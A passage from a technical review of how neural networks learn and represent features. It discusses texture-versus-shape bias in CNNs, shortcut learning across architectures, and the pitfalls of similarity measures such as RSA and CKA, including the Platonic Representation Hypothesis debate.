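| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on particular word pieces, and later more on grammatical categories. Its accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, so a test of its answers would have missed much of this change. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, some features specific to one language gave way to features shared by several. The effects are gradient-based estimates and people wrote the feature descriptions, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single estimate or description.

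The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied a crosscoder to the weights of the output matrix instead of to activations. Each row of this matrix turns the model's final activations into a score for one token. In Pythia-1B, 24 per cent of the features found peaked early and then decayed. Without the checkpoints before step 256, the figure was 0.02 per cent.

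In three Pythia models, the output matrix changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, when Ge et al. saw most features begin to form. He et al. also found that a model can represent a feature before its output matrix can express it. By step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's final activations could predict almost perfectly whether a sentence needed a singular or plural verb, but the model's own choice of verb was still no better than chance.

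To test whether the output matrix causes such delays, they trained small models that differed only in how fast this matrix learned. When it learned faster, the models' answers caught up with the probes sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. When a feature first affects a model's answers may therefore depend partly on how quickly the output matrix learns. This evidence comes from one run per setting. The effect may also be smaller in larger models, because the output matrix holds about 42 per cent of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B.

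## Do different architectures learn different features?

Architectures are hard to compare because published networks with different architectures have usually been trained differently too. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture. Much of the disagreement is about whether the results come from the architecture, the training or the test.

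### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise an object by combining edges into parts and parts into a whole shape, as many researchers had thought. Their cue-conflict images have the shape of one class and the texture of another. They made these by style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of a second. For an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent, and its top three answers included no kind of cat.

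The researchers made 1,280 of these images from 16 everyday categories, using only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The shape-bias score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network's answers match the shape in 20 images out of 100, the texture in 60 and neither in the rest, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25 per cent. A network whose answers match the shape in 5 images and the texture in 15 gets the same score, although 80 of its answers match neither.

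| Tested on cue-conflict images | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

All four networks are convolutional and more than ten years old, yet the score varied among them by a factor of 2.5.

Geirhos and colleagues then redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. The original network had the same architecture, so the architecture can't have been what made it rely on texture.

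Tests with BagNets suggest why training on ordinary ImageNet favours texture. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image and can't relate one patch to another. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet trained on ImageNet had the right category among its top five answers 70.0 per cent of the time. A BagNet trained and tested on the redrawn pictures managed 10.0 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Small patches therefore predict ImageNet labels well, so a network can do well on ImageNet while making little use of the whole outline.

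### Shape information that the answers didn't follow

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compared the effects of architecture, training objective and data augmentation. Augmentation randomly alters the training images, for example by cropping or blurring them, while keeping their labels. Networks usually classified images by texture even when shape could be decoded from their hidden layers.

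Augmentation affected shape bias more than architecture did. Networks followed shape more often when trained with looser crops and added blur, noise and colour distortion. This makes sense, because a tight crop may show only a patch of fur, which has a texture but no outline, while blurring removes fine texture and leaves the outline visible. Comparing networks that differ in both architecture and augmentation therefore can't show which one caused a difference in shape bias.

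### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test itself, partly because the cue a network follows in a conflict may not be the one it depends on in ordinary photographs. The images also don't isolate texture, since a boat with the texture of chairs keeps some of the chairs' contours and colours. The texture fills the background too, which Wolff and Wolff had already found to make a large difference. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

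Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time:

- **Global shape:** cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the pieces.
- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6 by 6 grid, so that each piece is about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** apply a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges.
- **Colour:** convert the photograph to greyscale.

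They divided accuracy on the altered photographs by accuracy on the originals, so a low score means that the network needed the missing cue. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. These are some of the results, as percentages of normal accuracy:

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
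| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. They also conclude that modern training or designs can greatly reduce the reliance on local shape. The two ResNet-50 rows are the best evidence for the effect of training because they share an architecture.

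The claim that local shape matters more than texture is less secure, because the researchers weakened the two cues by different amounts. By their own measures, a nearly identical filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in ImageNet photographs, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18 per cent of the shape. A stronger filter would presumably have done more damage. Comparing networks within a column is safer, since they were all given the same altered photographs.

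Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied thin strips from along the joins of a shuffled picture onto the intact original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the strips alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54 per cent of its normal accuracy and full shuffling reduced it to 7 per cent, so the strips caused about half as much loss of accuracy as shuffling. For ConvNeXtV2, the figures were 91 and 35 per cent, so the strips caused about a seventh as much. Part of the basic ResNet-50's apparent reliance on local shape may therefore be sensitivity to unfamiliar edges, although the strips also interrupt some real contours.

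Some networks were trained on images with similar edges, because CutMix, a common form of augmentation, pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues list, eight of their 12 networks used CutMix. These kept between 44 and 76 per cent of their accuracy when local shape was weakened, while the other four kept between 22 and 42 per cent. ConvNeXtV2 was trained with CutMix and EfficientNet wasn't, so the large gap between them may have little to do with their designs. The training recipes differ in other ways too, so CutMix may not be the cause. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between augmentation and their alterations may have affected the results.

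The remaining gap between networks and people depends partly on how the networks' answers are scored. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When they took the most probable category as the answer instead, ConvNeXtV2 kept 74.8 per cent of its accuracy when local shape was weakened, close to the 76.3 per cent for people.

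### What is left of the texture claim

The older networks usually chose the texture's class on Geirhos and colleagues' images. This texture bias is not inherent to convolutional networks, because changing the data, the augmentation or the training recipe changed what the same kind of network relied on.

Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and it can contain small shapes. Many bottles side by side, for example, form a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the contour of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by their necks, wherever they appear, could therefore count as relying on texture in one study and on local shape in the other.

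However, the shuffling results are hard to explain if a network only adds up evidence from separate patches. A BagNet limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels included the right ImageNet category in its top five answers for 86.4 per cent of images. Pieces 37 pixels wide should therefore contain enough information to identify most objects, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy when they were shuffled. Even allowing for the artificial edges that shuffling creates, the ResNet-50 seems to have used relations between neighbouring patches as well as their contents.

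Which cue matters most also depends on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on several medical and satellite datasets, with the same basic augmentation as for photographs. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled the scores:

relative accuracy = (altered accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

On average, the networks trained on photographs lost the most performance when shape was weakened. Compared with the other groups, those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images depended more on texture. We would expect this from the images, since stains and skin tones help with some diagnoses, and a field seen from above is mostly a repeated pattern.

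Results varied even within ImageNet. For 88 per cent of its 1,000 classes, a network lost more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebras, corn and stone walls. A single score for a network averages over classes that may require quite different cues.

Earlier training also affects which features a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same satellite pictures, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. Weakening texture or colour reduced performance by up to 20 per cent less in the networks that started from ImageNet weights.

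### Different designs trained on the same pictures

Researchers can isolate the effect of architecture by training several designs on the same generated data. Lampinen and colleagues did this with pictures of a single object that had one of ten colours, one of ten textures and one of ten shapes. They trained plain convolutional networks and ResNets to identify all three features, so the networks could not use one feature in place of another, as they can in a cue-conflict test. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its result, *f*(*h*), to its input, *h*, so information from earlier layers can pass through unchanged.

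The researchers measured explained variance after the final pooling step, which averages the activations over positions in the image. Colour explained the most variance in the plain networks, while shape explained the most in the ResNets. Yet both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest, and colour briefly explained the most variance in the ResNets before shape overtook it. In both designs, the differences between features were smaller one layer later, just before the output.

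In the earlier competition between colour and shape, by contrast, ResNet-50 favoured colour. The two findings are compatible, since a ResNet may rely on colour when either feature would give the right answer but devote more of its representation to shape when it must output both. The experiments also used different ResNets and slightly different pictures.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that these residual connections may favour features that combine information from a large area. But adding them to their simple feedforward networks didn't change the advantage of easy features over hard ones. The plain convolutional networks also differed from the ResNets in depth and filter size, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the design mattered.

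The ResNets' preference also depended on the task. In another experiment, each picture contained three objects. The networks had to classify the colour, texture and shape of one object and determine whether the other two matched in each feature. The researchers sorted the ten values of each feature into two groups to make the classification and matching tasks comparable. On these tasks, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both architectures.

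To find out why, they made the changes separately. With one object and two-way labels, the ResNets still represented shape most strongly, but by a smaller margin. When they added two objects that the network could ignore, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. The extra objects therefore seem to have caused most of the reversal. Whether ResNets represent shape most strongly depends on the task, even when the objects have the same colours, textures and shapes.

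### Which architecture takes a shortcut?

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) compared feedforward networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers on a shortcut based on position. Suhail and Sethi added a 4-by-4-pixel white square to every training image, in a different place for each class, so a network could classify an image from the square's position alone. They used four datasets, which contained handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs.

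They tested each network on images with the squares and on images without them:

accuracy difference = accuracy with squares − accuracy without squares

Nearly every network was almost perfect with the squares and much worse without them. The difference was largest for vision transformers, smallest for convolutional networks, and in between for feedforward networks. Longer training and a higher learning rate both increased the difference.

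This score doesn't adjust for how accurate each architecture would be if trained without the squares. Suppose two networks both reach 100 per cent with the squares. Tested without them, the first scores 60 per cent and the second 50, so the second seems more dependent on the shortcut. But if training on clean images would have brought the first to 95 per cent and the second only to 70, the shortcut lowered the first network's accuracy by 35 points and the second's by 20. Small vision transformers often need more data than convolutional networks to classify images well, so this difference could explain part of the reported gap.

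In a revised version of the paper, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2025) report a narrower conclusion. Convolutional networks tend not to rely entirely on shortcuts at lower learning rates, while vision transformers almost entirely ignore the real image features, especially without positional encodings, which normally give a transformer the location of each image patch. If the shortcut was again the position of a square, the networks without encodings must have detected it another way, for example from where the square fell within a patch.

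The result may not extend to other shortcuts either. When Scimeca and colleagues made colour, shape, size and orientation equally predictive, all three kinds of network relied on colour almost entirely. An architecture can affect how available one cue is without making the network more prone to shortcuts in general.

### Different measures, different rankings

Even for a fixed set of trained networks, the ranking depends on the measure. Kutluozen and colleagues compared seven pretrained image networks on their underwater and Wild West scenes, with each figure's horizontal position and depth as the features. Forward *R*² is again a linear probe's score for recovering the positions, and reverse *R*² is the share of variance that the positions explain. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions when a probe trained on one drawing style is tested on the other.

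| Network | Units | Forward *R*² | Forward *R*², untrained | Reverse *R*² | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.257 | 0.47 |
| DINOv3, base | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.188 | 0.46 |
| DINOv3, large | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.169 | 0.48 |
| DINOv2 | 768 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.224 | 0.34 |
| DeiT | 768 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.186 | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 768 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.174 | 0.34 |
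| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.325 | 0.27 |

The first six are vision transformers. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, DeiT from labelled ones and CLIP from images with captions. Within the DINOv3 family, forward *R*² rises from 0.855 in the small model to 0.914 in the large one, while reverse *R*² falls from 0.257 to 0.169. The larger model represents positions better by the first measure but less strongly by the second.

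The positions reach 38 per cent of the maximum reverse *R*² possible with 12 positions in the small model and 26 per cent in the large one, which implies maximums of about 0.68 and 0.65. Spreading variance over more directions would lower the maximum, but it hardly changed, so this doesn't seem to be the main reason reverse *R*² is lower in the large model. The large model's leading directions must contain relatively more information about things other than the positions.

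The forward ranking is no more reliable. Larger DINOv3 models decode positions better even before training. If we subtract the untrained scores to estimate what training added, the small model gains 0.41 and the large one 0.17, which reverses the order. But subtraction favors the small model, because the large one starts at 0.74 and has less room to improve.

ResNet-50 has the highest forward and reverse *R*² of the seven networks. Its untrained version has an even higher forward *R*², so the high score is not evidence that training made positions easier to decode. In the other drawing style, the trained ResNet-50 has a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.46 for the untrained one. The large DINOv3 model has the lowest reverse *R*² but the highest correlation across styles, so how the networks rank depends on which measure is reported.

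### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

We can't learn whether architecture makes vision transformers represent shape more strongly than ResNets just by downloading one of each and probing them, because the two models may also differ in training data or image size. In Burgert and colleagues' comparison, for example, ConvNeXtV2 first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, and EfficientNet received images of 456 by 456 pixels while most of the others received 224 by 224. To attribute a difference to architecture, we need to train both designs on the same images, with the same objective and augmentation.

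Training every architecture with the same settings may be unfair. A learning rate that suits a ResNet may be too high for a transformer, and Suhail and Sethi found that the learning rate affects reliance on shortcuts. It is better to tune each architecture separately, with the same number of attempts, and choose the settings by validation accuracy before measuring any preference. We should also compare the networks both after equal amounts of training and at equal accuracy, because one architecture may learn more slowly than another.

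Layers are harder to match, because a transformer and a ResNet have no layers that correspond exactly. The choice of activations can affect the result as much as the choice of network. In the base DINOv3 model, reverse *R*² was 0.188 for the activations that summarise the whole image and 0.284 for the average of the patch activations, a slightly larger difference than the one between the small and large models. One solution is to measure every layer and compare the curves. Another is to choose the layer by a rule set in advance, such as always using the last one before the output.

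A wider layer gives a probe more inputs, so comparisons between architectures need a separate control for width. The extra inputs may explain some of the improvement in the untrained DINOv3 models, although those models also differ in depth. We could train versions with equal widths, or project each layer onto the same number of random directions before fitting the probe. Each network also needs its own untrained version as a baseline.

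We should use the same family of probe for every network, and the test pictures and the numerical coding of the features must also be the same. But we should choose the probe's penalty separately for each network, because a fixed penalty put the untrained DINOv3 model at a disadvantage.

Comparing architectures requires more than one trained network of each, because two networks of the same design can differ because of their random starting weights. Lampinen and colleagues averaged over 32 runs of each design, but published models such as DINOv3 usually come as a single trained copy of each size. The order of feature preferences in Lampinen and colleagues' ResNets also changed when the pictures contained extra objects, so a comparison should cover more than one task before anyone describes a preference as a property of the architecture.

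## Does a high similarity score mean that two networks learned the same features?

Comparing two networks unit by unit rarely works. The networks may have different numbers of units, and even if they have the same design, different random starting weights can lead the fifth unit of a layer to respond to different things in each network. Researchers therefore usually give both networks the same inputs, such as a set of pictures, and check whether inputs that are close together in one network's representation are also close together in the other's.

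### Two tables for the same inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, does this in three steps:

1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each.
2. For each network, make a table of how dissimilar every pair of inputs is. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of activations. Another is the distance between them.
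3. Calculate the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair of inputs once.

The two small XOR networks described earlier show how this can go wrong. One has units for "at least one bit is 1" and "both are", and the other has units for "only the left" and "only the right". These are the squared distances between their representations:

| Pair of inputs | First network | Second network |
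|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between the columns over all six pairs is −1, the lowest possible score, even though the two networks compute the same function. Hermann and Lampinen, who give this example, suggest that real networks score higher because a wide layer probably contains some units of both kinds.

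Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular alternative. In its linear version, we subtract a layer's average activations from those of each input and fill a table *K* with the dot products of the results, so that *Kᵢⱼ* is large when inputs *i* and *j* move the activations in the same direction. If *L* is the same table for the second network, then

linear CKA = Σ *KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ *Lᵢⱼ*²)

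where each sum runs over all *i* and *j*. The score is between 0 and 1, and rotating or rescaling a whole representation doesn't change it. For the two XOR networks it is 0.2, which looks like weak agreement. But if we pair the first network's inputs with the second's at random, the average score is 0.6. A similarity score needs a baseline as much as a probe's accuracy does.

### Same task, low score

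Hermann and Lampinen used RSA to compare the networks they had trained to name the colour, shape or texture in a picture. They used ten pictures of every combination of features, or 10,000 in all, which gives about 50 million pairs of pictures.

| Networks compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two trained to name shapes | 0.62 |
| Two trained to name textures | 0.41 |
| Two untrained | 0.62 |

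Two networks trained to classify textures had a lower similarity score than two untrained networks. Networks trained on different tasks scored even lower, and each was more similar to an untrained network than to the other. The low scores between tasks fit the earlier probing results, since training on each task strengthens a different feature. The task affected the scores much more than the layer or architecture did.

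They also compared networks trained on lists of bits that contained a linear feature and an XOR feature. Networks that relied on the linear feature were much more alike than networks that had to use XOR. A network trained to report both features looked very similar to one trained with a perfectly predictive linear feature, although it had learned XOR as well. CKA and two other versions of RSA gave much the same pattern.

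In the 2024 study of easy and hard features, Lampinen and colleagues extended this test to many pairs of features, training five networks to report both features in each pair. Two networks that computed the same two parity features each scored as less similar to the other than to a network that computed only linear features. If the scores reflected what the networks compute, networks trained on the same pair should have scored as the most similar. Their 2025 article adds that the linear features used the same input bits, and that the "easy" network's representations could not be used to solve the hard tasks.

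This matters for comparisons between models and brains, where researchers often treat the agreement between two people or two animals as the highest score a model can be expected to reach. Lampinen and colleagues point out that two brains might compute the same feature in incompatible ways. A model could then reach the supposed maximum without computing that feature.

### Why one strong feature can decide the score

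Part of the trouble is that hard features have several incompatible representations, as the XOR networks do. The other part is variance, and the formula for CKA shows how much it matters. Suppose a network represents an easy feature *a* with a variance of 10 and a hard feature *b* with a variance of 1, roughly the ratio in the earlier parity experiment. The features are independent and lie along separate directions. We can compare this network with three others:

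| Second network represents | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Only *a* | 0.995 |
| Only *b* | 0.10 |
| *a* with variance 10 and a different hard feature *c* with variance 1 | 0.99 |

The last two networks in the comparison share one of two features, yet their score is nearly perfect. Each shared direction adds the product of its two variances to the numerator, so a feature with ten times the variance in both networks counts a hundred times as much. Distances have a similar bias, because a feature that moves the activations further changes the distances more. Using cosine distance, which ignores the overall size of the activations, did not remove the problem in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

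Two networks can get a high similarity score even if they share little besides their strongest feature. A low score doesn't show that they learned different features either.

### Are large models converging?

Despite these problems, similarity scores are the main evidence for an ambitious claim about large models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares the pictures and sentences that networks are trained on to the shadows in Plato's cave, where people see only the shadows of real objects.

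They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and simplicity bias pushes networks towards the same simple solutions. They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Some networks learn to give two observations a large dot product if they often occur together:

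dot product of *x* and *y* ≈ log[*P*(*x* given *y*) / *P*(*x*)] + a constant

If every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description, the probabilities are the same for pictures and text, so both kinds of network arrive at the same table of dot products. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover such captions. They also expect that specialised systems might keep using shortcuts instead of converging.

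"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured similarity by mutual nearest neighbours, which is the average share of an input's *k* closest inputs that are the same in both networks. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were more similar to one another. The paper also compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. Better language models were more similar to the vision models, even though most of the vision models had never been trained on text. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. With lists of ten neighbours, that means fewer than two in common on average, compared with about 0.1 neighbours expected by chance among 1,024 inputs.

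### How much of the trend is chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learn. One is width. For linear CKA, the average score over all random pairings of *n* inputs is

√(*D*₁*D*₂) / (*n* − 1)

where *D* is a network's effective number of dimensions: the square of its total variance, divided by the sum of the squared variances of its principal components. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations with 100 effective dimensions each score about 0.10, and two with 400 score about 0.39. The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper networks offer more chances of a high one.

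To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network many times and repeat the whole search for the best layers each time. If *s* is the real score and *τ* is the level that only 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, then

calibrated score = (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or 0 if this is negative

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement of the inputs.

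The second half of that conclusion is in doubt because calibration itself can remove a real trend, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The highest shuffled score comes from the layers with the most effective dimensions, which needn't be the layers where the networks really agree. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose a layer in advance, either in the middle or at the end, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration. They regard global convergence as an open question.

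*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a different kind of global convergence. For each network, it links all the inputs with the shortest possible tree, then counts the links that the two trees share. This overlap rose with model size even after calibration, but the trend faded when the links also had to match in length. However, every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the shared ones, so the measure mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour result.

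### Agreement about categories, disagreement about details

Agreement between neighbours also depends on the number of inputs to choose from. A car's nearest neighbour may be any other vehicle among 1,024 pictures, but with millions, the two models can pick different neighbours: a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured how much an input's nearest neighbours in the vision model DINOv2 overlap with its nearest neighbours in the language model OpenLLaMA. With ten neighbours, the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to 0.008 among 15 million. It stayed stable when they instead set the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the inputs. Shi and colleagues argue that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller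 region when inputs are dense. They are right, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed much more closely under the same test, so the vision and language models do seem to disagree over fine details.

The trend with ability may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured ability with reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer models did not continue the older models' trend, though it partly continued when they used the original language benchmarks. They kept the vision models fixed, so better vision models might still raise the agreement.

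One of their experiments shows the effect of variance directly. Using long descriptions of ImageNet photographs, they compared the similarity between vision and language models with the similarity between two vision models. The vision-language similarity was 83 to 92 per cent of the vision-vision similarity by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent by RSA. Three directions carried 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. With only those three, RSA between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when the researchers restored the others. The other directions weren't noise, because models of the same kind matched on them.

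I think the evidence supports convergence on broad categories, at least for pictures and text. If simplicity bias is one of the causes, as Huh and colleagues suggest, we'd expect networks to share easy features first.

### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

With a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, we can compare networks in more detail by looking for each latent's counterpart in another network. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this for two small language models trained on the same text, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia is a transformer, which can access every earlier token, while Mamba compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size.

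The researchers learned a dictionary of 24,576 latents for every layer of each model and ran a million tokens through both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent whose activations correlated most with its own. They repeated the search in a second Pythia model with a different random seed and in a second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia.

| Where they looked for a match | Average best correlation |
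|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia with a different seed | 0.76 |
| Same Pythia, new dictionaries | 0.81 |

By this measure, changing the architecture lowers similarity by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. The baselines make this better evidence than a single similarity score. The comparison may favour Mamba slightly, though, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so there were twice as many latents to search. An average can also hide differences between individual latents. For 90 per cent of them, the Mamba match was between 0.22 worse and 0.14 better than the match in the second Pythia.

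The best-matched latents, with correlations near 1, typically responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix, while more complex latents usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two complex latents can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. The agreement is therefore clearest for the easiest features, as it was with RSA. Wang and colleagues also found that the two models use a similar mechanism to continue repeated sequences, although Mamba tends to store information about a token one position later.

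A second comparison shows why baselines matter. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98 per cent of Mamba-130M's latents align with one in Pythia-70M. The score for a pair of latents is the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is active. The best matches scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and the researchers chose 0.35 as the threshold for alignment after seeing this range. They had no baseline for the scores expected by chance. A latent that is active on every token would score 0.4 with any latent that is active on 40 per cent of them, whatever either one detects. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the two models learned the same features.

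Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several networks, can also reveal differences between them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some latents for features found in only one model. It compares a Qwen model with a Llama model and reports a Qwen feature that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. These features probably reflect the training data more than the architecture. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The crosscoder found fewer features specific to the mixture of experts than to the ordinary model, but the paper leaves checking what the features mean to future work.

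### Using similarity scores with measurements of features

Researchers can compute a similarity score without first naming a feature, so it can reveal differences that probes and explained variance miss. Suppose two architectures give the same results on those measures for colour, shape and texture, but their similarity score is much lower than that of two networks with the same architecture and different seeds. The two architectures must differ in something the other measures missed, and researchers can look for it by examining the pairs of inputs whose similarity differs most between the two networks.

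Researchers should check whether an apparent difference between two networks comes only from where they recorded the activations. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of AlexNet that differed only in their random seeds. A linear regression predicted one network's values from another's very well before each layer's nonlinear function but only moderately well after it, and the predictions improved again before the next nonlinear function. When the researchers undid the function, applied the linear map and then reapplied the function, most of the apparent difference disappeared.

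We can learn more from a high similarity score by using regression to remove a known feature from both representations and then comparing what is left. In the earlier example, the two networks that shared *a* but had different hard features had a CKA of 0.99, which drops to 0 when *a* is removed.
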